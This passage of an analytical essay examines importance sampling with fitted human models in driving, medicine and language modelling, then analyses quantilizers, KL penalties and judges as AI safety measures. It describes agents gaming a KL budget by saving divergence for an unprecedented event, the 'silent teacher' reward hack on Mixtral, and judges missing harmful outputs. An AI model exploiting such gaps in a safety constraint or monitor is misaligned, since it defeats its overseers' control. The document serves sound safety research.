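Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2017) point out in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* that normal driving dominates the fit of a single curve, which may cause large errors in the tail. They replaced their single curve with several joined together, including a separate one for the tail. The new version needed 7,840 simulated lane changes, compared with 12,320 for the single curve and an estimated 55 million for direct simulation. Both versions gave similar crash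 rates, about 7.4 × 10⁻⁷ per lane change. This agreement is evidence about human drivers only if the two versions had different human densities in the numerator, because versions that differed only in the proposal would have to agree.

### Changing the fitted tail

A fitted curve can be wrong because its parameters are uncertain or because it has the wrong shape. Huang, Arief and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing*, measured the error from uncertain parameters. They fitted exponential curves to 12,304 lane changes at about 30 metres per second, then generated many alternative sets of parameters that the same data could have produced. For each set, they reweighted the existing simulations by the ratio of the new density to the old one instead of running new ones. Allowing for the uncertain parameters raised the upper limit on the crash rate to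 about 1.5 times its previous value.

The effect was larger in a test with a known answer. The test used observations drawn from a normal distribution to estimate its mean and standard deviation, then used importance sampling to estimate the chance of a value more than five standard deviations above the mean. The true chance is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. The table shows how often a 95 percent confidence interval contained it.

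| Observations behind the fit | Counting only sampling error | Counting the uncertain fit as well |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8% | 94.3% |
| 1,000 | 6.3% | 94.4% |
| 10,000 | 19.0% | 94.9% |

The better intervals contained the true probability as often as claimed, but they were not very informative. With 100 observations, their average width was 46 times the probability they were estimating. They were reliable only because the data came from a normal distribution and the fitted curve was also normal.

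Huang and Lam (2019), in *On the Impacts of Tail Model Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, estimated the chance that a sum of independent quantities exceeds a high threshold, using only the observed values and no fitted curve. When the quantities had a heavy tail, the estimate was more than five orders of magnitude too low in 92 of 100 runs with 100,000 observations, and in 75 runs with a million. The 95 percent confidence intervals they got by resampling the data did not expose the problem. In one heavy-tailed case with a true probability of 1.9 × 10⁻⁷, the intervals contained the truth in only 4 percent of runs, even with ten million observations. With 10,000 observations, 97 of the 100 intervals had zero width. The method worked well for normally distributed quantities.

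They then fitted a Pareto curve to the largest observations and extended it beyond them. The result depended on where they took the tail to begin. With the curve fitted by maximum likelihood, these are the shares of 95 percent intervals that contained the true probability of 5.7 × 10⁻⁸.

| Observations treated as the tail | 10,000 in total | 100,000 in total | 1,000,000 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
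| Top 5% | 90% | 27% | 0% |
| Top 1% | 90% | 77% | 80% |
| Top 0.5% | 87% | 90% | 97% |

Each figure comes from only 30 runs, but the pattern in the first row is clear. A Pareto curve doesn't quite fit the top 5 percent of this distribution. With little data, the intervals are wide enough to include the true probability anyway, but with more data they shrink around the wrong value. An engineer who didn't know the true probability might think the narrower intervals meant a better estimate.

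All of these quantities were synthetic, and a lane change is one act by one driver, so the exact figures don't carry over to traffic, but the general trade-off does. In *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities under Varying Distributional Assumptions* (2025), Ahn, Juneja and colleagues put the number of samples needed to estimate a tail probability p at about 1/p without assumptions, and note that common assumptions about the distribution reduce it. Fewer samples are enough if the assumption is true, but nobody can check it in the far tail without collecting the additional samples.

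### Simulating whole drivers

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues replaced the three numbers, which leave out most of what a driver does, with neural networks that drive. They trained the networks to imitate drivers in public videos of an American highway, then surrounded the automated car with five cars driven by these networks. To make accidents more common, they changed the cars' starting positions and speeds and the 404 weights in the final layer of the driving network.

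The "human density" in this scheme combines a normal distribution that O'Kelly and colleagues fitted to the 404 weights across their set of networks with distributions of starting positions and speeds that they chose by hand. The numerator of the importance weight is the probability of drawing a particular network and starting arrangement. A given network acts the same way under the target and the proposal, so the probabilities of its actions cancel. The importance weights therefore correct for how unusual a network is among networks trained on the same videos. If all the networks have learned to make a manoeuvre too seldom, it stays too rare after weighting.

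The method produced between 2 and 20 times as many dangerous events as direct simulation. In one test, 100,000 weighted runs gave an estimated probability of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ for a very near miss (standard error 0.9 × 10⁻⁵), and 1.3 million direct runs gave 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ (standard error 0.3 × 10⁻⁵). The two estimates agree within their errors, but again both used the same imitators. O'Kelly and colleagues write that the probability is meaningful only to the extent that the distribution of human driving can be estimated, and that their sampler can still find dangerous situations when the distribution is wrong. Finding those situations doesn't require accurate weights, because an engineer who sees the car crash can fix the fault without knowing how often it would have happened.

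Later work reported much larger speedups. In *Nature* in 2023, Shuo Feng and colleagues trained the surrounding vehicles to attack the automated car at critical moments, and reported tests a thousand to a hundred thousand times faster. As in the earlier work, they weighted the results back to a model of ordinary traffic. The same year, in *Nature Communications*, Xintao Yan and colleagues improved the traffic model itself, adjusting their simulated drivers until crashes occurred with real-world frequencies and patterns. Comparing simulated crashes with real ones is the right kind of check for a tail, and it requires data on how often real crashes happen.

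### Clinicians in the denominator

Medicine turns the weight upside down. A hospital with a new treatment policy would like to know how patients would fare under it before trying it on anyone. It has records of what doctors did and what happened next. Off-policy evaluation weights each recorded decision by the probability that the new policy would have made it, divided by the probability that the doctors would have made it:

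weight = π(a | s) / h(a | s),

where π is the new policy, a is the treatment and s is the patient's condition. For a course of treatment with several decisions, the analyst multiplies the weights together. The company had no use for this arrangement, because it can simply run its imitator. A hospital can't run an untested policy on patients, so the same calculation answers its question.

The human density is also easier to estimate here, because the analyst needs it only for treatments that doctors gave. But the rarest decisions get the largest weights. If doctors give some treatment to 3 percent of similar patients and the fitted model says 1 percent, the weight is three times too large. If a course of treatment includes five such decisions, the patient's weight is 243 times too large, and that one patient can dominate the estimate.

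The best-known case is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It recommends doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for intensive-care patients with sepsis, and its developers used importance sampling to evaluate it on past patients. It makes a decision every four hours, or 18 over three days. If a policy recommends exactly one dose at each decision, only patients whose doctors gave that dose every time get a weight above zero. If doctors agree with the policy on each decision independently with probability 50 percent, one patient in 262,144 gets such a weight. At 80 percent, 1.8 percent of patients do, or about 180 in a hospital with 10,000 records. Omer Gottesman and colleagues warned in the same year that such evaluations can depend on very few patients.

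*Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues, 2018) used fitted models of doctors to estimate how well other treatment policies would perform. It found that the accuracy of these estimates depends strongly on how well the model is calibrated. In a well-calibrated model, doctors choose the treatments it assigns a 20 percent probability about 20 percent of the time. On real medical records, neural networks could be badly calibrated. A much simpler method, which finds the most similar recorded patients and counts how many got each treatment, was better calibrated and gave better estimates.

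A hospital can check calibration against real decisions, which the company can't do for bad approvals. But both this check and the simpler method work by counting. If the simpler method looks at the 100 most similar patients, the lowest nonzero probability it can give is 1 percent. For a treatment that doctors choose once in a thousand cases, its estimate is therefore either zero or at least ten times too high.

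There is evidence that a fitted density can even work better than the true one. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that estimating the old policy from the same records used for the evaluation often gives a smaller error than using the true probabilities. Suppose doctors toss a fair coin to choose between two treatments, the new policy always gives the first, and everyone who gets the first treatment recovers. Out of ten patients, seven happen to get it. With the true probability of 0.5, each of the seven has a weight of 2, and the estimated recovery rate is 14/10, or 140 percent. With the observed frequency of 0.7, each has a weight of 1/0.7, and the estimate is exactly 100 percent. More patients than expected got the first treatment, and the fitted density corrects for this because it was estimated from the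 same records.

This advantage doesn't extend to rare actions in the numerator, because it depends on the records containing the treatment often enough for its observed frequency to be informative. The clerk's 30,000 replies contain no bad approvals, so the only sampling accident to cancel is the zero itself.

More recent work corrects the weights after fitting them. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this reduced the average error in a policy's estimated value from 2.99 to 0.71 on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded tasks, and from 0.176 to 0.110 on a task of balancing a pole on a cart. Both are benchmarks, where researchers can run the new policy to find its true value, but no hospital can do that with patients.

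### A source with known probabilities

The most direct way to test a fitted model is to fit it to data from a source whose probabilities are known. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell did this in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022). As stand-ins for human speakers, they used generative models trained on natural text, which let them compute the exact probability of any sequence. They then trained new language models on samples from these generative models and compared the new models' probabilities with the true ones.

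The new models underestimated the probability of sequences from the language, and the underestimate was greater for rarer sequences. More training data reduced this error but did not eliminate it, and the error was worse when the language was more predictable.

Any imperfect model must underestimate its source's own sequences on average, because the KL divergence from source to model, an average log ratio, is positive whenever the two differ. The model need not underestimate the rare sequences most. Since probabilities sum to one, it must also give some other sequences too much probability. LeBrun and colleagues found this excess in rare, ill-formed sequences, which they made by altering good ones, and not in the common sequences.

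A fitted model could therefore mislead the company in either direction. If bad approvals are something the clerk does, but rarely, the model will tend to make them too rare, and the estimate of h(A) will be too low. If the network treats them as distorted versions of ordinary approvals, the model will tend to make them too common, as the imitator does. The company would have to know which case applies, and that may differ from one wording to the next.

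It could repeat the experiment with a pretend clerk by writing a program with a known rate of bad approvals, drawing 30,000 replies from it, training an imitator on them and comparing the rates. This would be a useful test of the training method but would show little about the real clerk. Pretend clerks with bad-approval rates of one in a million and one in a billion would each produce 30,000 clean replies at least 97 percent of the time, and an imitator trained on those clean replies could not reflect the difference.

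The experiment dates from 2022, and today's language models are far larger. But size alone wouldn't solve the problem of the two pretend clerks, because the problem is in the data.

### Models of people in general

Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues published in 2025, is the most ambitious fitted human model so far. It is a large language model further trained on the results of psychology experiments. *Not Even Wrong* (Pirolli and colleagues, 2025) reports that the data included more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 tasks, and that Centaur outperformed every model built for a single task.

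Pirolli and colleagues object that predicting behaviour doesn't explain it, and that Centaur leads towards a model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that Centaur is compared with people mostly on whether their outputs match, so a system that thinks and one that doesn't could be rated as equals. Both are serious objections to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but they matter less for importance sampling, which needs only the probability of each output, not an explanation of it.

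A third criticism does matter. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) accepts that Centaur predicts people well but finds that the model's generated behaviour differs systematically from theirs. One of the tests was reversal learning, a type of task included in Centaur's training, in which participants must adapt their choices when the rewards change.

A model can predict people well but simulate them poorly, because for each prediction it is given what the person really did up to that point. Imagine that people choosing between two options repeat their last choice 90 percent of the time, and switch mainly when it stops paying. A model that ignores the payments and always gives 90 percent to repeating would have a log loss of 0.33 nats per choice, less than half of the 0.69 it would get by guessing. In a simulation, it would switch at random, whether or not its last choice had stopped paying.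 If the company computes h(x) for a long reply by multiplying the predictions for each word, those predictions need to be right even after sequences of words that the clerk rarely writes, where there are the fewest records to test them against.

The dataset is large but spread over many tasks, with an average of about 62,500 choices by 375 people in each. By the rule of three, a response that nobody gave in 62,500 independent choices could still have a rate of nearly 5 × 10⁻⁵. If only certain people are inclined to give that response, the relevant sample size is 375, and up to 0.8 percent of the population could be so inclined. A good average score over held-out choices adds little evidence about such rare responses, for the same reason that it was little evidence about bad approvals in the company's case.

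Researchers who use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents have compared the spread of answers as well as the average. In 2024, James Bisbee and colleagues asked ChatGPT to answer political survey questions in the character of real respondents. The averages were close to the human ones, but the answers varied less. Even a modest loss of spread can make a simulation produce extreme values far too rarely. Suppose a human quantity follows a bell curve, and a simulation gets the mean exactly right but makes the standard deviation 20 percent too small. A study that compared only averages would find no error, but the simulation would produce a one-in-740 value about 15 times too rarely and a one-in-a-million value about 700 times too rarely.

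### Where the true tail was known

LeBrun and colleagues knew the exact probabilities of rare sequences, and Huang and Lam knew those of rare sums, but people did not generate the data in either study. The medical and Centaur studies used data from real people, and the researchers could check the models on common choices but not on choices too rare to appear in the records.

Driving is the exception, because the police count crashes. Zhao and colleagues cite 240,000 to 610,000 reported lane-change crashes a year in the United States, and 2.99 trillion miles of driving in 2013. In their recordings, a car cut in with a closing gap once every 7.64 miles. If that rate holds nationwide, there are between 0.6 and 1.6 reported crashes per million such lane changes. The simulated rate, 0.74 per million, falls inside that range.

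This is encouraging, but it is a weak test. The simulated car braked automatically, and most real ones did not. The police figures include cars that scrape each other side by side, and leave out unreported crashes. Any of these differences could have cancelled out errors in the fitted curves. Still, a thousandfold error would probably have shown up. Even this rough comparison is possible only because the crash reports cover trillions of miles, and they describe the average driver rather than any particular one.

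## What does this mean for a quantilizer or a KL penalty?

Quantilizers and KL penalties both hold an AI system close to a base distribution. Their safety guarantees are relative to that base, which in practice comes from an imitator rather than a person. How much of the guarantee carries over to the clerk depends on how far the imitator's distribution, m, is from the clerk's, h, and the company can't measure that distance where it matters.

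### The quantilizer's cost guarantee

Let c(a) be the cost of action a that the designer's utility function leaves out, and suppose it is never negative. Since a quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as its base D does, we can multiply by c(a) and add up over all actions:

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a).

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most the base's expected cost divided by q. Carey restates Taylor's proof that no strategy limited to raising probabilities by a factor of at most 1/q has a better worst case. He also shows why the cost must not be negative. If some actions have hidden benefits of up to G, those benefits can cancel hidden costs in the base's average, and a quantilizer may pick only the actions with hidden costs. The bound then rises by G(1 − q)/q, which is 99G for q = 0.01.

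Suppose each bad approval costs the company £50,000 and the other replies cost nothing. The clerk's expected cost is 5 pence per reply, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that uses the clerk as its base would have an expected cost of at most £5 per reply.

Now put the imitator in the clerk's place. Let C be the largest possible cost, and let TV be the total variation distance between h and m, which is the total probability that m adds to the replies it makes too likely. The imitator's expected cost exceeds the clerk's by at most C × TV, so

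quantilizer's expected cost ≤ (clerk's expected cost)/q + C × TV/q.

For the clerk and the imitator, TV is 0.000099. The first term is £5 and the second is £495, so the quantilizer may cost up to £500 per reply. If TV were 0.01, the second term alone would be £50,000. No reply can cost more than that, so the guarantee would rule nothing out. The quantilizer could actually cost that much. If the imitator moved 1 percent of its probability to bad approvals and the utility function ranked them first, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would make a bad approval every time.

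An imitator also reaches a distance of 0.01 if it ends just one more email in a hundred with "Kind regards" than the clerk does. The company could count only the differences that involve bad approvals, but then it would need h(A). It could also use Pinsker's inequality, by which TV is at most √(KL/2). To show that TV is below 0.01 this way, it would have to show that the KL divergence from the clerk to the imitator is below 0.0002 nats. Even for a perfect copy of the clerk, the best upper bound that a million replies could guarantee was 106 nats.

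### Limits on the ratio

Instead of using a quantilizer, a designer could directly limit the ratio of each action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the base distribution. The logarithm of the largest such ratio is called the Rényi divergence of infinite order. For a quantilizer with q = 0.01, it is at most ln 100, or about 4.6.

These logarithms add, so the ratios multiply. If the agent is at most 100 times as likely as the imitator to write any given reply, and the imitator is at most 100 times as likely as the clerk, then the agent is at most 10,000 times as likely as the clerk. But the designer controls only the first bound. The second is the largest value of m(x)/h(x) over all replies, including those nobody has seen the clerk write, and it is infinite if the imitator ever writes something the clerk never would.

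### A penalty on KL divergence

Developers of language models more often use a KL penalty. They train an agent π to maximise its average reward R minus a penalty for leaving the base:

average R − β · KL(π‖m).

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy by setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero, which gives

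π(x) proportional to m(x) · exp[R(x)/β].

Suppose a flawed reward gives 1 for approving an unverified account and 0 for anything else, and β is 0.1. Each approval's probability is multiplied by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, before rescaling. The agent would then approve 2.2 percent of the time with the clerk as the base, and 69 percent with the imitator.

Some schemes instead set a fixed limit on the KL divergence. For a single request, a policy that always approves has a divergence of ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats, from the imitator and ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, from the clerk. A limit of 10 nats would therefore allow this policy with the imitator as the base, but not with the clerk.

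Training the imitator well doesn't close this gap. Behavioural cloning minimises KL(h‖m), as *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026) sets out, but safety depends on KL(π‖h), the divergence from the agent to the human. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) notes that nobody can calculate this divergence without access to the human's policy.

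*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies what this mismatch allows, beginning with an example that has only two outcomes. In the company's terms, the example has a clerk who never approves an unverified account, an imitator that does so once in 10,000 replies, and an agent identical to the imitator.

| Divergence | Value in nats |
|---|---|
| Clerk to imitator, which training controls | 0.0001 |
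| Agent to imitator, which the penalty controls | 0 |
| Agent to clerk, which matters for safety | Infinite |

The example shows that two small divergences don't guarantee that a third is small. On its own it is not very alarming, since this agent gives a bad approval only once in 10,000 replies. Cohen and colleagues consider their theorem about unprecedented events more worrying.

### Events that have never happened

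The theorem is about an idealised imitator that uses every computable model of the person. Each model starts with a prior weight of 2^(−length), where length is the number of bits in its program, and the imitator updates the weights as it observes the person's actions. This is Solomonoff induction, which formalises the preference for simple explanations.

Let E be an event that has not happened before, such as the first request in a new currency. For any program that models the clerk, there is a second program that behaves identically until E happens and then does whatever earns the most reward. The second program is Δ bits longer because it needs descriptions of E and the reward, a target for how much reward to get, and code to search for a policy that reaches the target.

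The second program's prior weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the first's. The two programs make identical predictions about everything before E, so no number of the clerk's records can change this ratio. When E happens, the imitator assigns reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least 2^(−Δ). An agent can switch to that behaviour with a total KL divergence of at most Δ bits, even if the clerk would never behave that way. If Δ were 20, the probability would be at least about one in a million, and the KL divergence would be at most 13.9 nats.

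The agent incurs this penalty only once, and it can imitate the clerk until E happens and save its whole budget for the switch. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't yet happened, and some always remain. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

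How much this matters depends on Δ. The paper describes the fixed part of Δ as small, consisting of code for a search, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. But even a 100-character program takes 800 bits at 8 bits per character, or about 555 nats, so the theorem doesn't show that a budget of 10 nats would fail. Over a million replies, however, 555 nats averages less than 0.0006 nats per reply, and a developer who monitors the average divergence would hardly notice it. The theorem also shows only that such a policy exists. A real training process might not find it, and no one can run Solomonoff induction exactly.

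Replacing KL with another measure of distance doesn't necessarily help. With a limit on total variation distance, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the expected reward, even if the base is a perfect copy of the person. Under a limit of 0.01, an agent could put 1 percent of its probability on a reply the clerk would never send. A KL limit at least rules out any reply that has zero probability under the base.

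### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also tested the idea on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model that was near the state of the art then but is far behind current models. Mixtral wrote a conversation between a teacher and a student. A reinforcement learning agent then took over the teacher's part and was rewarded when a small sentiment classifier scored the student's replies as positive, with higher scores earning more reward. The base was Mixtral itself, and each 256-token conversation had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats.

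The agents learned to send empty replies. If the teacher was silent, the student tended to be silent too, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. An agent used most of its KL budget in the first few turns to establish the pattern. Mixtral then predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no KL divergence. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for more turns and more rewards.

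GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the more heavily optimised teacher.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10-nat agent against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

Doubling the length of the conversations while keeping the same budget halved the divergence per token. Even so, the 10-nat agents were silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents were silent more often. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence, not the average per token.

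The researchers did seven training runs with one base model and discarded one because its agent had not learned to earn much reward. They acknowledge that the simplicity of silence doesn't come from its earning the most reward, so one step of their theoretical argument remains untested. They also had to guess at the human distribution, because nobody can look up how likely a silent teacher is in human writing. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000, and they find it implausible that the teacher keeps answering with silence in even that share of real conversations. That sounds right for conversations, but Mixtral learned from text in general, which may include blank worksheets and unfilled templates.

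### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). The paper's imitator keeps a set of models of the person that are still plausible given the records. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person to act. The example below uses two plausible models of the clerk.

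| Reply | First model | Second model | Probability used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a bank letter | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Refuse | 0.4 | 0.4499 | 0.4 |
| Approve | 0 | 0.0001 | 0 |

The imitator acts on its own 95 percent of the time and asks the clerk the other 5 percent. It never approves an unverified account by itself, and the company doesn't have to find out which model is right.

Call the lowest probability ν(x). If the true clerk is among the plausible models, ν(x) ≤ h(x) for every reply x. Then π(x)/ν(x) is at least π(x)/h(x), and so

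KL(π‖ν) ≥ KL(π‖h).

Any limit on the agent's divergence from ν now also limits its divergence from the clerk. The same inequality would restore the quantilizer's guarantee, since ν(x)/q ≤ h(x)/q for every reply x it sends without asking. Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

A model stays in the plausible set if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. If the true model starts with weight w, it stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. A smaller α is therefore safer, but it keeps more models in the set, and they disagree more often.

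Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tried this on a simulated travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients, with 531,441 possible models of the agent and α = 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 time steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average across 20 runs, and no client ever quit. Only about 12,300 of those steps involve a client's request, so it asked on about 4 percent of them. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker. It limits the expected sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities to about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if all the models start with equal weight.

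The main weakness is the assumption that the true person is among the models. This held by construction for the travel agent, but no one can write down a list of programs that certainly includes the clerk. Choosing α also requires an estimate of the weight w that the true clerk would have on that list. An exact version would take too much computation. One could use several trained networks as the plausible models, but if they all overestimate the probability of a bad approval, even the lowest estimate is too high. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse such an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

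Even a perfect version would need someone available to answer its questions, though less and less often. In a situation unlike anything in the records, the models' predictions may differ so much that the imitator does nothing but ask. An agent that stays this close to human behaviour also achieves less than a more capable system could.

### A limit that doesn't mention the clerk

The company could avoid the problem by setting an absolute limit on bad approvals. Suppose each automated reply saves £2 of the clerk's time. At £50,000 per bad approval, the imitator is worth using if

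m(A) ≤ 2/50,000 + h(A) = 0.00004 + h(A).

The limit includes h(A) because the clerk also makes bad approvals, which the imitator would replace. The company can leave h(A) out, which makes the limit slightly stricter, so not knowing h(A) only makes the company more cautious than it needs to be.

To check the limit, the company needs only m(A). It can estimate this by importance sampling, as Angell and colleagues did, with a judge to recognise bad approvals, because the target is now the imitator, whose density the company can compute. At a rate of 10⁻⁴, the imitator's bad approvals cost £5 per reply, so it fails the test. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can produce bad approvals up to 100 times as often as its base, so if it also saves £2 per reply, it passes only if m(A) is at most 4 × 10⁻⁷. Angell and colleagues report estimates far below that, but their brute-force checks used only 10,000 samples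 per query, too few to confirm them.

If a good proposal is hard to build, the company could use Liu and colleagues' method, which samples only from the original model and periodically moves effort towards half-written replies that seem more likely to end badly.

The calculation still depends on people because they write the emails. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful queries without trying to trick the target. The estimated probability of a harmful answer was 5 × 10⁻¹² for one query and 1.5 × 10⁻³ for one of its 25 rewordings. The company therefore has to average over the emails people actually send. It needs only samples for this, because if it draws emails from its logs, their probabilities cancel in the weights. But the logs don't contain next year's scams. For longer exchanges, Angell and colleagues suggest having a simulated user write the other side, which again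 requires a fitted human model, but as a source of samples instead of a density.

To claim instead that the imitator is no worse than the clerk, the company would need evidence that h(A) is at least as large as m(A). A clean record can't provide this, because a clerk who never makes a bad approval would also produce one. But a long enough clean record can provide evidence that the imitator is worse. If the company had 300,000 clean replies, the rule of three would put h(A) below 10⁻⁵, and the imitator's 10⁻⁴ would be at least ten times higher.

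An absolute limit covers only the harms its judge can recognise, so it lacks the protection that a human base distribution offers against harms nobody has listed.

### When the judge is wrong

Suppose the judge misses a share u of bad approvals and wrongly flags a share f of all other replies. The probability that it flags a reply is

(1 − u) · m(A) + f · [1 − m(A)].

Importance sampling estimates this quantity, not m(A), and more samples only make that estimate more precise. With u = 0.2, f = 0.001 and m(A) = 10⁻⁴, the judge flags 0.00108 of the imitator's replies, almost 11 times the true rate of bad approvals. In a million replies, it flags about 80 bad approvals and about 1,000 harmless replies.

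If the company knew u and f exactly, it could solve for m(A):

m(A) = (flagged rate − f)/(1 − u − f).

But a small error in f has a large effect. If the company believes that f is 0.00105 instead of 0.001, the formula gives 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, and an imitator that should fail the 4 × 10⁻⁵ limit passes. Having a person recheck every flagged reply is safer, because it removes the false alarms. The estimate is then 8 × 10⁻⁵, so the imitator fails, as it should.

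Rechecking doesn't find the bad approvals that the judge missed. The company can estimate u by showing the judge known bad approvals from the proposal. If the judge misses 100 out of 500, u is about 20 percent, with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. In practice, each approval needs its importance weight, because u is a share of the imitator's bad approvals, not the proposal's. The estimate covers only the kinds of bad approval that the proposal produces and that someone can identify.

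The company might also use the judge as a filter and block every reply it flags. The imitator's true rate of bad approvals would fall to 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is within the limit. But if the same judge then tests the filtered imitator, the measured rate will be zero no matter what share of bad approvals the judge misses. The company would need to run the test with a second judge that doesn't make the same mistakes.

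A quantilizer on top of the filtered imitator could still raise the rate of missed approvals to 2 × 10⁻⁵/0.01, or 0.2 percent of replies. Over 10,000 requests, that is up to 20 bad approvals, costing £1 million, and the judge would flag none of them. Angell and colleagues list the judge's errors as a limitation of their method and warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that evades detection.
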